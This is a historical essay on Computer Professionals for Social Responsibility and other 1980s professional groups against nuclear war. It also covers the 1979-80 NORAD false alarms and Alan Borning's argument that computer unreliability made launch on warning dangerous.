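# Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility and the professional anti-nuclear groups of the 1980s

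## The professional groups against nuclear war and the founding of CPSR

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) was an American organisation of computer scientists, programmers and engineers who opposed the growing use of computers in nuclear weapons systems. It grew out of an email discussion in October 1981 at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), a corporate laboratory in California, and lasted until 2013. Its members focused mainly on war for most of the 1980s and later turned to privacy, electronic voting and the internet. Doctors, physicists, architects, psychologists, lawyers and teachers also formed professional groups against the arms race in these years, on the theory that people in their line of work knew something about nuclear war that the public needed to hear.

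The fear of nuclear war behind these groups had grown quickly. In December 1979 NATO decided to station new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe, and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. President Carter then asked the Senate to postpone its debate on SALT II, a treaty to cap both sides' long-range nuclear weapons. Ronald Reagan won the presidency in November 1980 on a promise to rearm, and during his first year in office he and members of his government talked publicly about limited nuclear war as a real possibility. The alarm lasted at least until the end of 1983, when the new missiles arrived in Europe and about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas.

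Most Americans who acted on this fear did so as ordinary citizens. The nuclear freeze campaign, which grew from a 1980 proposal by the arms researcher Randall Forsberg, asked both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Anybody could join, and in June 1982 close to a million people rallied in New York for disarmament. A surgeon's signature on a freeze petition counted the same as anyone else's, whereas the professional groups tried to make use of their members' professions. By 1984 these groups were common enough for Doris Miller, one of the psychologists' leaders, to write of "occupation-defined anti-nuclear groups" as a familiar type.

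### The groups and what their members claimed to know

Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR) was the oldest of the medical groups, and other groups, including CPSR, imitated it. Doctors in Boston founded it in 1961, it faded, and other doctors revived it in the late 1970s. They could speak with authority because they knew what blast, burns and radiation do to people, and how few hospital beds a bombed city would have left. Faculty and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology formed the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) in 1969 to protest against the military uses of research. Its scientists and engineers could explain how weapons work, and they later took a leading part in arguing against missile defence.

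Outside these two groups, members' professional training was less closely related to nuclear war. Architects/Designers/Planners for Social Responsibility began in 1981, and Sperry, in *Architects/Designers/Planners for Social Responsibility*, describes its taste for satire. The group pointed out in an early poster that a nuclear exchange would destroy humanity's cultural achievements, including buildings, along with the people. In the mid-1980s, when the government was still encouraging householders to build bomb shelters, the group held a competition to design one. One entrant submitted a blank page titled "Emperor's New Clothes" as the ideal shelter. The joke drew on professional knowledge, since architects know what a backyard structure can withstand, but they knew only about as much about the wider arms race as any other educated person.

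Psychologists started three separate groups in 1982, one national and one each in California and New York. According to Psychologists for Social Responsibility's *Our History*, the three made contact and agreed to join forces. Members worked on "psychic numbing", the way people stop feeling a danger too large to take in, and on how nations come to picture their enemies. Their first major project, a manual for public speakers on enemy images, came out in 1986. The psychologists claimed expertise on the state of mind of the public and its leaders, whereas the doctors had claimed expertise on the weapons' effects.

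Lawyers formed at least two organisations in 1981. The Lawyers Alliance for Nuclear Arms Control concentrated on treaties, and the Lawyers' Committee on Nuclear Policy argued that international law already forbade the use of nuclear weapons. Educators for Social Responsibility, a group of teachers, followed in 1982 and worked on how to talk about nuclear war with children who were already frightened of it.

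The physicians', architects', psychologists', educators' and computer professionals' groups all ended up with "for Social Responsibility" in their names. The scientists' and lawyers' groups did not. Because the phrase doesn't refer to weapons, when the Cold War ended the psychologists could turn to peacebuilding, the architects to prisons and the computer professionals to privacy without renaming their groups. The Lawyers Alliance for Nuclear Arms Control had to change its name.

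A great many computer professionals worked in the arms race, whereas people in most of these other occupations, such as psychologists and teachers, could oppose it from outside. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020), the fullest history of CPSR's first decade, describes how military money dominated university computing research and how Silicon Valley had grown through military contracts. Lockheed's missile and space division employed 24,000 people there through the 1980s, nearly twice as many as the chip maker Intel and about five times as many as Apple.

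Some activists therefore treated the problem as one of jobs. In Boston, High Technology Professionals for Peace, active by 1984, tried to find its members work outside the defence contract system. In Santa Clara County, a revived 1960s group called the Technology and Society Committee wanted to move the whole local economy towards civilian work, and members with defence jobs risked losing their security clearances. Neither approach required outsiders to listen to experts, since an engineer who left a missile project took some labour away from it even if the public never heard why. CPSR's founders instead put most of their effort into getting people outside the industry to listen.

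### The founding of CPSR

Severo Ornstein, who started it, was about fifty and had spent much of his career on military-funded work. In the 1950s he wrote specifications for SAGE, the Air Force's computerised air defence system. Later, at the Massachusetts firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, he helped build the first switching computers for the ARPANET, the Pentagon-funded forerunner of the internet. He moved to PARC in 1976. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Severo Ornstein* (2015), he said the work at Bolt Beranek and Newman had been getting more and more military. PARC suited someone with such qualms because Xerox funded it and, as Finn and DuPont point out, researchers knew it as a place to do advanced computing without pressure to apply for money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

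In his memoir *Computing in the Middle Ages*, Ornstein (2002) recalls that he began to fear for his life soon after Reagan's election. Neither the American nor the Soviet government seemed to him to understand what the weapons would do, and he thought a blunder by either side was entirely possible. In October 1981, a series of statements by Alexander Haig, then Secretary of State (the memoir mistakenly calls him Secretary of Defense), prompted Ornstein to write a message describing his worries and announcing a new discussion group. He sent it to everyone at PARC over the internal mail system.

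Ornstein later said that this took some nerve because his colleagues never discussed politics at work. Replies came almost at once. Some people told him that he had no business raising such things there, and others held that the country had to be strong. Others shared his fear and began talking among themselves. Ornstein gave this account thirty-four years after the event, so how the replies divided is uncertain, but the list clearly started as an argument, and CPSR grew out of the people who agreed with him.

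The group soon began meeting in person, and people from outside Xerox came too, including Stanford researchers and graduate students, others from the computer industry, and local activists. Finn and DuPont quote Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist, who in 1982 described the group's question as what computer professionals "could do to contribute to the movement for nuclear disarmament".

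Ornstein did not at first want another organisation, because of the overhead. He changed his mind for two reasons. Computing was closely tied to the arms race, and he thought the public saw computer people as wizards of a sort, much as it saw doctors and priests, and might listen to them where it would not listen to a shoe salesman. The first reason rests on what computer people knew and did, while the second rests on their prestige and would have applied even if they were wrong.

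Sources date CPSR's founding to 1981, 1982 or 1983, and each year is defensible. Schuler's *CPSR dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award* (2013), the notice that announced the end of the organisation, gives 1981, the year of Ornstein's message. Stanford University Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records, 1980-2007* (2025) gives 1982, when the discussion group became an organisation. The third year, 1983, is when CPSR became a legal corporation. SNAC's *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility*, an entry in an online directory of archives, is the best record of the months. It dates the discussion group to October 1981, the organisational meeting to June 1982 and incorporation to March 1983. The members chose the name at a meeting in Palo Alto in the summer of 1982, quite possibly the June one.

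Also in March 1983, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", a research programme for a defence that would destroy Soviet nuclear missiles before they could reach their targets. CPSR became best known for opposing SDI, but its members had begun their work well over a year before it was announced.

After incorporating, CPSR opened an office in Palo Alto and started a quarterly newsletter. Its published guidelines made education its main work and, because it was a non-profit, ruled out lobbying for particular bills. Chapters soon formed in other cities, at first where people had ties to the Palo Alto group. Ornstein retired from Xerox at about this time. He and his wife Laura Gould, also a computer scientist at PARC, had planned to live in Europe, but they stayed because nobody else was available to run the organisation.

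### The general statement

In 1982 Brian Cantwell Smith, CPSR's first president, circulated a "General Statement" for people curious about the group. Members had argued over the text at several meetings. It introduces CPSR broadly, as "an alliance of computer professionals concerned about the impact of computer technology on society", then narrows to the role of computers in the threat of nuclear war. The signatories deplore the use of their own knowledge and skills to build weapons that "contribute less to our security than to our common peril". Unlike the doctors in PSR, who were warning of injuries they would be unable to treat, CPSR's members were describing something that they and their colleagues were making.

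CPSR at first defined its purpose narrowly. Its first annual report named as its primary concern the "increasing role that computers play in the arms race" and the ways misuse of computers might make nuclear war more likely. But the organisation remained open to broader issues, and as early as 1983 Peter Hubbard, a member in San Jose, complained in the newsletter of a drift away from the nuclear issue and asked the editors to say what the organisation was for.

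Members also agreed to argue in public mainly from what they knew about computers, though they had strong moral and political objections to the arms race. In the first newsletter, Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at PARC, and John Larson, her co-director of the Palo Alto chapter, described the local meetings as a place to learn the history and politics of the arms race and to discuss the morality of technologies designed for global war. In public, members were to "comment specifically on the role that computers play" in nuclear weapons and strategy.

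They suffered fairly little for doing this. Early members told Finn and DuPont that PARC's managers did not support the activism but did not threaten anyone over it. Chip manufacturers a few miles away were firing workers, many of them immigrant women, who tried to organise unions. Finn and DuPont think it helped that CPSR presented its cause as a moral choice by professionals and never as a labour dispute. Still, a major computing conference refused CPSR a booth, and some members lost research opportunities in a field funded largely by military grants.

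### An earlier attempt: Computer People for Peace

An earlier anti-war group in computing, Computer People for Peace, had a much wider programme. It started in New York out of the movement against the Vietnam War. The Outline's *Remembering the ’70s activist group that tried to save us from the tech industry* cites two histories of scientists' activism, one dating the group's founding to 1968 and the other to 1969. The first puts the membership at about 200. Joan Greenbaum, a programmer from the early days of IBM mainframes, sat on the steering committee and took turns editing the newsletter, *Interrupt*. Kagan later interviewed her for the magazine *Logic*.

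The war was one of many concerns for the group's members. In 1971 they called activists to a big computer conference in Atlantic City to protest corporate racism, automation that put people out of work, and the use of computer systems for social control. They joined a lawsuit over surveillance by the New York police. They also raised $100,000 in bail for Sundiata Acoli, a computer programmer and one of the Black Panthers then on trial in New York, but the judge refused to release him. The group had disbanded by 1974.

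CPSR members could belong to either party and hold any view on policing or unions, while joining Computer People for Peace meant accepting broader political commitments. In 1972 representatives of Computer People for Peace told Congress that they could not honestly let the public believe that programmers knew how to build data banks with the privacy protections people needed. CPSR would rely on the same form of argument a decade later, with experts testifying about the limits of their own technology, but the members of the older group saw no need to keep their politics out of it. Some of CPSR's early members knew of the group and drew on it, though they looked to the doctors for a working model.

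## What CPSR took from Physicians for Social Responsibility

PSR began after a talk in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in March 1961 by Philip Noel-Baker, a British disarmament campaigner who had won the Nobel Peace Prize. He described how radioactive fallout from weapons tests had reached children's teeth and asked doctors and biologists to study the danger. As they left, Bernard Lown, a Boston cardiologist, told two colleagues that this was their responsibility. One of them, Alexander (2013), thinks Lown may even have said "social responsibility". In *The origins of Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR)*, he traces the group's name, which he finds cumbersome and "somewhat inaccurate", to that remark.

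About a dozen doctors and scientists were soon meeting in Lown's living room. They looked for medical literature on what a hydrogen bomb would do to a crowded city, found nothing satisfactory, and split into teams to write it themselves.

### The 1962 papers and the revival

*The New England Journal of Medicine* published the doctors' work in May 1962. They based the severe attack it described on a simplified version of a congressional subcommittee's estimate of what the Soviet Union would aim at Boston: a 20-megaton bomb on the city and an 8-megaton bomb on an air base about 20 miles away, both exploding at ground level. For the effects, they used data from Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the wartime firestorms in Hamburg.

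Jake Miller's *Chain Reactions* (2018) summarises the results. The explosion would destroy everything within four miles, including deep blast shelters and most of the area's hospitals. Of Greater Boston's 3.3 to 3.7 million people, about two million would die at once and another million would need medical care. Even 15 miles out, people in shelters would probably die under collapsing buildings or suffocate as the fires used up the oxygen.

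In a second paper Lown and two colleagues, Victor Sidel and Jack Geiger, considered what the surviving doctors could do. Patients would ask for euthanasia in numbers no doctor had ever faced, and neither the Hippocratic Oath nor the American Medical Association's codes of ethics offered an easy answer. They concluded that physicians had to take up "a new area of preventive medicine, the prevention of thermonuclear war".

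Newspapers covered the papers widely, and requests for reprints exceeded the supply. The Defense Department asked the group to help work out the medical problems of an attack. PSR grew to several hundred members across the country. *Why and How Should Physicians Mitigate Threats of Nuclear War?* (Lee, Kellis and colleagues, 2025) gives PSR part of the credit for the 1963 treaty that ended American and Soviet tests above ground, though one of its authors sits on PSR's board and many other groups had campaigned against testing.

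Activity dwindled in the late 1960s. Alexander blames détente, the Vietnam War and troubles at home, and the treaty had presumably removed some of the urgency by stopping most of the fallout. One member, Richard Feinbloom, kept up the group's non-profit registration. In 1978 Helen Caldicott, an Australian paediatrician, and other doctors began to revive it. Abraham, who edited the revived group's newsletter, recalls in *Physicians for Social Responsibility* (2021) that the people who wrote the 1962 papers also took up the work again. The new PSR therefore was already registered and had a name and a respected set of publications.

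The timing fits a pattern described in the social history *Medical profession and nuclear war*, in which doctors' activism usually rose when government policy made nuclear war seem more likely. Lown had meanwhile lost faith in the American group. In Russian Peace and Democracy's interview *Lown, Bernard*, he said that by 1978 or 1979 it was "clear that we had failed". He founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) in 1980 with the Soviet cardiologist Yevgeny Chazov and others. According to IPPNW's *1981 Airlie House Congress Declaration*, 73 physicians from twelve countries, including the Soviet Union, drew up the conclusions of its first congress. IPPNW, with PSR as its American affiliate, had 145,000 members in forty countries by 1985 and won that year's Nobel Peace Prize.

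Doctors in this second wave gave talks about the bomb falling on their listeners' own city, which let people who would have skipped an article on missile ranges picture their own hospital destroyed. In February 1980 they held a two-day symposium at Harvard on an attack on Boston. In a petition described in The Harvard Crimson's *Experts Urge Nuclear Weapon Control*, they told President Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev that medical treatment would be impossible after a nuclear war. In IPPNW's scenario for Boston, reported in The Harvard Crimson's *Prevention When There Is No Cure*, 2.2 million of the area's 3 million people would die immediately and 80 per cent of the doctors would be killed.

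Caldicott also advised doctors whose patients asked about the Russians to look at them and say, "I'm worried about your children," according to an old profile reprinted by Synapse (2019), a student newspaper in San Francisco. This was probably good advice for keeping an audience's attention, but it didn't answer the patient's reasonable question about Soviet intentions.

### The doctors' argument and its critics

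PSR argued that no medical response to a nuclear attack would be possible, because most of a city's doctors would be dead, its hospitals destroyed and hundreds of thousands of people injured. It held that doctors have a duty to prevent any condition they cannot treat. Since they could not prevent a war through clinical work, they had to tell the public and its leaders what the war would do.

The first step was the strongest because it lay within medicine, and the second was ordinary public health. Doctors who know the harm smoking does also know the remedy, but they learn very little about how to stop governments from using a bomb by studying what it does to a body. A supporter of nuclear deterrence could accept every casualty figure in the 1962 papers and conclude that the United States needed more missiles to deter an attack.

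Critics complained from the start that PSR was passing off politics as medicine. Members of the *New England Journal*'s own editorial board opposed printing the 1962 papers because they considered nuclear weapons a political subject, but the editor, Joseph Garland, held out against them. The critics had a better case twenty years later, when PSR opposed a Pentagon plan to treat wounded soldiers in civilian hospitals. Pentagon planners expected a conventional war in Europe to send home far more wounded than the 18,000 beds in military hospitals could take, so they asked civilian hospitals to promise another 50,000. PSR argued that being so ready for mass casualties would invite escalation to nuclear weapons. It urged hospitals to refuse, and some did.

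The Association of the United States Army (AUSA), a private group that supports the Army, was furious. Its *Doctors Obstructing Plans for Combat Medical Care* accused PSR's members of having "put political goals ahead of concern for the lives" of soldiers. It also pointed out that the American Medical Association and the American Hospital Association had both endorsed the plan. AUSA had a point, because surgeons have no special expertise in whether spare hospital beds make generals more willing to use nuclear weapons.

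IPPNW faced a harsher version of the charge because Soviet doctors helped to run it. The editor of *The Lancet*, in *Geopolitical Issues and Responsibilities of Medical and Scientific Journals*, recalls "incredible criticism" of it as an alleged vehicle for Soviet propaganda. A hostile essay in the American magazine *Chronicles* complained that by opposing only nuclear war, the doctors could avoid taking positions on conventional wars then being fought, such as the one in Afghanistan. Physicians for Civil Defense, a rival group, agreed in its 2015 press release *Activist Doctors Still Disseminating Flawed, Dangerous Advice on Nuclear Weapons* that the weapons' effects were devastating, but rejected PSR's conclusions.

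PSR defended physicians' activism in a statement of purpose written shortly after its founding, which Alexander quotes. The statement gives the physician two roles. As a scientist, he studies the medical effects of war and shares what he learns. As a clinician, he has to make life-and-death decisions on uncertain data, which makes him "an active participant, not only an impartial supplier of information". PSR's aims therefore included building support for disarmament as well as supplying facts. The historian Paula Michaels, whom Miller interviewed, defends the doctors on different grounds. She thinks that counting how many doctors would survive an attack and deciding not to count them are both political acts.

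Both replies show that doctors may speak about nuclear war. Neither shows that they are right about hospital beds, or about a freeze.

PSR never fully kept to an expert witness model, in which members of a profession argue in public only, or mainly, about what their training qualifies them to judge. Keeping to that model has drawbacks too. Laucht (2017), in *Transnational Professional Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War in Britain*, finds that British expert groups could lose the public's trust by sounding either too political or too neutral. The Atomic Scientists' Association, which nuclear scientists formed in 1946, refused to take political positions, and Laucht thinks this contributed to its collapse. The doctors' Medical Campaign Against Nuclear Weapons set policy by a two-thirds vote of its members and grew from about 1,100 members in 1981 to 3,500 in 1985. The two groups worked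 in very different decades, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### What CPSR borrowed

CPSR very probably took its name from PSR, which had used the words "for Social Responsibility" for two decades and was at the height of its fame. The evidence is indirect. Finn and DuPont call PSR one of CPSR's main inspirations. Ornstein said in the Computer History Museum interview that the founders had looked to the physicians "quite a lot", but he was talking about how they organised themselves. Nobody in either account says that the name came from PSR. The architects had also taken up the phrase before CPSR did, so CPSR's founders may have thought of it simply as what such groups called themselves.

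The record is much better for the appeal to technical expertise. Finn and DuPont describe PSR as CPSR's model of how to remain a professional while holding a moral position. On 23 August 1982 four CPSR members, Keane, Kliszewski, Trigoboff and Nowicki, discussed what made PSR effective and whether "purely" technical expertise could serve political ends. That question was especially relevant to PSR. A doctor who describes a burns ward is giving technical information, but the audience hardly needs further argument to be horrified, whereas an account of how software fails has no such effect.

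Lucy Suchman had raised a related question that July, whether members should say that computerised weapons were wrong or only that they would not work, and she often led the discussions that followed. Calling the weapons wrong would have put off colleagues who disagreed about the arms race. The technical argument could win over people who did not object to the military, and it later did. David Parnas, for example, was the best-known computing critic of SDI but did not share all of CPSR's objections to computers in nuclear weapons research. However, opponents could answer the technical argument by promising to fix the weapons, and members who thought the weapons immoral would still object to them if they worked.

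Brian Cantwell Smith strongly preferred the technical arguments, especially those about the limits of computers. Most of CPSR's early writing followed him, though it usually ended with a moral conclusion. Members explained why nobody could make a computer system reliable enough, then argued that nobody should trust one with decisions about nuclear war. The doctors had argued in much the same way, and in both cases experts told the public what their own profession could not do. Such admissions are more believable than experts' usual claims about their abilities because they don't bring the profession prestige or income.

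Alan Borning, a leading CPSR member, published an article on computer reliability and nuclear war in the magazine of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War in 1984.

Caldicott wanted PSR to remain the educational arm of her movement, much as rules kept CPSR mainly to education. She hoped that a separate organisation she had founded, the Women's Party for Survival, would lobby Congress. CPSR had no such partner for lobbying. Its version of the doctors' public talks was a slide and audio show about the risks of computers in war, with a training packet for speakers. By 1987 Steve Berlin of the Boston chapter was touring the country with it.

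CPSR also copied PSR's system of local chapters. Each chapter chose its own projects, but at first the Palo Alto members decided what CPSR would concentrate on nationally.

### Where the model fitted badly

Ornstein came to think that copying PSR's chapters "may've been a mistake". He told his interviewers in 2015 that doctors live everywhere, whereas the computer researchers CPSR wanted were concentrated around Palo Alto and Boston, with a few other clusters, so there was hardly anyone to start a chapter in a place like Montana. In 2018 he told Finn and DuPont that small chapters could not hold together.

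The membership figures only partly support his view. CPSR grew quickly under this structure and peaked in 1988-89 with 21 chapters and 3,100 dues-paying members. The average chapter had about 150 members, plenty for a monthly meeting, though some chapters must have been very small. Membership then fell to 2,100 by 1991 and 1,800 by 1995. The chapter system had not changed in 1989, but the Cold War was ending and foundation grants had dried up, so much so that CPSR might not have been able to pay its staff. Ornstein himself said that the fall of the Berlin Wall undid the organisation, because the threat no longer seemed immediate. The chapter system probably did more to limit CPSR's spread than to cause its decline.

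A difference in how the two professions earned their living mattered more. A few doctors had worked for the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that made the first atomic bombs, and Lee and colleagues note that some of their research on plutonium was unethical. But no hospital depended on the arms race for its budget, and if PSR got everything it wanted, its members would go on seeing patients as before. Computing research did depend on the Defense Department. Ornstein explained that a congressman who knew nothing about computers would still vote money for them if he heard that they helped to bomb the enemy. CPSR was therefore asking its own profession to give up part of its income, or at least to find it elsewhere.

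Computing's dependence on military funding made recruiting harder and meant that eminent computer scientists with grants to protect would appear on the other side. It also made the members who spoke out more convincing. Finn and DuPont think CPSR gained authority because people could see that its members were risking jobs and research contracts. PSR did not need a policy on who should pay for medicine to oppose nuclear war, but Gary Chapman, a former Army Special Forces medic who became CPSR's first executive director in 1985, wanted to address computing's dependence by moving government money for its research to the civilian National Science Foundation.

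### The dispute over civil liberties

When the Cold War ended, CPSR already had another subject, privacy and civil liberties online, which it had come upon by accident. In the mid-1980s Chapman and Ornstein wanted more variety in the newsletter and were receiving good articles on these issues. Few members took much interest at first. Then in 1990 the new Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigned for freedom on computer networks, gave CPSR $275,000 for civil liberties work. The donation was the largest CPSR had ever received and probably saved the organisation from collapse.

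Several founders disliked the result and said so in emails before a leadership retreat in February 1991. Terry Winograd complained that lawyers were producing most of the civil liberties work, and that their arguments were "legal and social ones, not technical ones". He thought his own professional knowledge had little to do with the work. Ornstein agreed that CPSR's expertise did not qualify it to comment on most of the underlying problems. Suchman said that people had called CPSR's course over the years both "drift" and "development". Jeff Johnson, a board member, wanted to revive the work on reliability and risk because critical military systems still used computers after the Cold War.

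Winograd and Ornstein were defending the expert witness model, and they were right about most of the new work, since a programmer knows no more than anyone else about what the Bill of Rights should protect. But CPSR's best result in this field had come from technical criticism. In a 1988 report on the FBI's national crime database, its members examined a proposed feature for tracking people, including those not charged with a crime. The FBI dropped the feature, and Eric Roberts, CPSR's president in 1991, said the report had received public credit for the decision. CPSR had also argued that the database was unreliable enough to flag innocent people, which was much like what its members had been saying about weapons.

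Winograd even suggested that CPSR divide into two organisations, one for civil liberties and one for a "left-wing computer-professional community". The second would have resembled Computer People for Peace more than the CPSR of 1982, which had asked nobody about their politics. CPSR did not split this way. Its Washington office under Marc Rotenberg lobbied officials directly and often successfully, and in 1994 CPSR helped launch a separate privacy group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, led by Rotenberg.

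PSR also widened its work, to the environment, violence and social justice, but this strained its claim to expertise less because nearly anything that injures people is arguably a medical matter. It kept working on nuclear weapons too, and its position within the profession improved. *Reducing the risks of nuclear war* (Abbasi, Ali and colleagues, 2023) addressed health professionals on the subject. Its signatories included former IPPNW presidents, the editors of *The Lancet*, the *British Medical Journal* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, and the editor of the *New England Journal*, whose predecessor had needed to overrule his own board.

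In August 2025 Lee and colleagues urged doctors to join PSR, IPPNW and the allied campaign Back from the Brink. These groups want the United States to end the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, commit never to use them first, take its long-range missiles off high alert, cut spending on nuclear weapons and negotiate their abolition. Lee and colleagues also tell doctors to press their representatives in Congress to support specific bills, which CPSR's early rules would have forbidden. They concede that most physicians still do not see this as part of their job.

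CPSR dissolved in 2013 after its membership had dwindled. In the dissolution notice, Schuler wrote that it had become a "big tent" covering workplaces, privacy, community networks and much else, and that membership organisations like it were declining everywhere. He thought its original worries about artificial intelligence in battle management, and about launching missiles on a warning before any warhead had landed, were "probably still pertinent".

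## The warning about computer error and accidental nuclear war

CPSR's members had worried publicly about accidental war from the start. In a 1982 advertisement for the *San Jose Mercury News*, which Finn and DuPont quote, they warned that "computer failure or human error, singly or in combination" could set off a nuclear war. Programmers knew better than almost anyone how computer systems go wrong, so CPSR was better placed to make this claim than any other about nuclear war. Other activists made it too, including Schaefer, a member of High Technology Professionals for Peace in Boston, who gave a similar warning in *‘Launch On Warning’* soon after a run of false alarms in the American warning system.

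Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, developed the argument most fully. He did some of the research for a graduate seminar in autumn 1982 and published a first version with the physicians' group IPPNW in October 1984. The magazine *Computers and People* (1985) reprinted it. The long version, *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987), appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, the journal of computing's main professional society.

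### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a mass Soviet attack. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, puts the number of missiles shown at 1,400. Staff had loaded a test tape of a simulated attack into a computer that somebody had mistakenly connected to the live warning system.

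Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a report attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a White House memorandum. Within a minute, officers at other command posts noticed that NORAD's display made no sense. The launch-detection satellites were working normally and had picked up no launches, and the radars found no trace of the 200 or more submarine missiles on the display. The senior duty officers held a Threat Assessment Conference, one level below the conference that brings in the president, and decided in under six minutes that there was no attack. By then ten fighters and the airborne command post meant for the president in a nuclear war had taken off.

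The next alarm came at 1:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. A display at the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States and, eighteen seconds later, more. The command telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of them. The screens cleared, then showed missiles launched from Soviet territory, while a Pentagon display showed submarine missiles. About 100 B-52 crews started their engines, and a command aircraft took off in Hawaii. The duty officers doubted the attack because the command posts were receiving different information and the numbers followed no logical pattern. They cancelled the alert after three minutes and twelve seconds.

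NORAD's staff took longer to find the fault. They left the equipment as it was, hoping the error would recur, and it did on 6 June. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memorandum written that day, records that some bomber crews again started their engines, though this time officers contained the alarm without convening a Threat Assessment Conference.

Engineers eventually traced both June alarms to one failed chip in a computer that passed NORAD's results to the other command posts. To test the lines, it constantly sent filler messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with a zero for the number of missiles. When the chip failed, random digits replaced the zero. The messages carried none of the standard error checks, such as an extra digit that reveals when the others have changed. Any chip can fail, but leaving out those checks was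 an elementary mistake, which Borning calls "a grave oversight".

### The case for the human checks

Brown told Carter that the November alarm caused him real concern but was, on the whole, reassuring. The system's design, he wrote, "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". After three more incidents in May and June 1980, he called the situation "very serious". Even then, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), he advised Carter to expect another false alert and trust "human safeguards" to prevent a crisis. Decades later, the defence consultant Peter Huessy defended the system in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report Debunking the Claim that False Warnings Nearly Led to War*, citing the same Senate investigation that Borning had used as his main source.

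Borning agreed with the defenders that the United States had been "nowhere near to launching its missiles", because people had time to notice the errors and procedure required independent confirmation, for example from radar. But he denied that this record showed what would happen in a crisis, when officers would be less ready to blame the computer.

He also worried about how each side would react to the other's precautions. The Soviets could have noticed some of the American preparations on 3 June and raised their own readiness, which American sensors would then have detected. The Pentagon said it had seen no such response. When reporters asked whether alerts could escalate in this way, Assistant Secretary of Defense Thomas Ross replied, "I'm going to duck that question."

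Borning gave the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, as an example of errors piling up. American commanders in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. Together the reports alarmed a senior American general, who feared they might trigger NATO's plan for an all-out nuclear strike. In fact, the supposed jets were swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's president, the bomber had broken down and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise.

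The record of caught errors is therefore weak evidence of how the checks would work in a crisis. Borning had no direct evidence either, and he said he was not trying to prove that the systems would fail. He argued that their reliability was in considerable doubt, and that a system that could help start a nuclear war had to meet a higher standard than any other. His argument seems right, although part of it depends on how people make judgments under pressure, which is a question for psychologists.

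Borning was also more careful than the advertisement, which had treated single errors and combinations of errors alike. He thought a war caused by an isolated computer or operator error was "probably not a primary risk", and worried most about several errors combining during a crisis.

### Launch on warning

Under a policy of launch on warning, a country fires its missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed. The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate only after confirming that it happened. Launch on warning requires people to recognize a false alarm before the deadline for firing, whereas a country that waits for explosions can survive a false alarm that nobody recognizes in time.

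Commanders had little time to check a warning. A missile took about 30 minutes to fly between the Soviet Union and the United States. Satellite data reached commanders within minutes of a launch, but the radars that could confirm it might need 15 minutes. That schedule left room for the six minutes spent on the November alarm, but six minutes was at least half the flight time of a Pershing II, one of the new American missiles in Europe, which could hit Soviet targets in 12 minutes or less. Missiles from submarines close to the coast could be faster still. William Odom, the White House aide who had forwarded Brown's report, once took a night call about a reported submarine missile launch off Oregon, which was also a false alarm. In the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*, he recalls wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

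Planners considered launch on warning because missiles had become accurate enough to threaten other missiles in their silos. The old American Titan II typically landed within about 1,300 metres of its target, and a newer Minuteman III within 280. A government that believed an attack was coming could launch its missiles before the enemy's warheads reached the silos.

Neither superpower announced a policy of launch on warning, but American officials kept the option open. General Ellis of the Strategic Air Command told Congress that the United States had the option and had to keep it. Bruce Blair, a former launch control officer, went further and testified that American forces were "operationally geared for launch on warning".

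The physicist Richard Garwin proposed a limited version in case American submarines became vulnerable. About 50 missiles would launch unarmed, and a coded signal would arm them in flight. He calculated that even if 1,000 random signals a minute reached the missiles, the risk of one matching the code would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second.

Borning accepted the arithmetic but called it "most misleading", because it covered only one of many things that could go wrong. Garwin's plan relied on infrared satellites alone, without confirmation from radar. The Soviet Union would also see 50 missiles coming and have no way of knowing that they were unarmed.

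Some officials shared Borning's doubts. The National Security Archive (2019) published a 1979 memorandum in which Odom objected to firing on electronic warnings because the systems were "just not good enough". He added that the missiles would hit empty Soviet silos. Borning pointed out that a government would probably activate launch on warning only during a crisis, to reduce the risk of an accident. It would then be admitting that it did not trust the warning system, yet relying on it when errors were most dangerous. In 1984 he called the strategy "foolhardy". The 1987 paper is more restrained but reaches much the same conclusion.

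### The limits of better engineering

Brown had promised repairs, and Borning agreed that ordinary good practice would make NORAD's computers much more reliable. He doubted that it could make them reliable enough, mainly because engineers have to specify in advance what a system should do in every situation. On 5 October 1960 the warning system reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty after a radar in Greenland picked up the rising moon, which nobody had thought about when writing the specification.

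Some computer scientists hoped to prove mathematically that programs were correct. Such a proof shows only that a program matches its specification, so it would not have caught a specification that left out the moon. Long use under real conditions usually exposes such omissions, but nobody could put both superpowers' forces on high alert just to test the software.

Repairs and backups introduce new errors. Borning cites an estimate that 20 to 50 per cent of software fixes create a new fault. Before the first space shuttle launch, engineers corrected a timing error, and the correction created a 1 in 67 chance that the shuttle's redundant computers would start out of sync. The fault delayed the launch, and it could not have occurred without the extra computers, which were there for safety.

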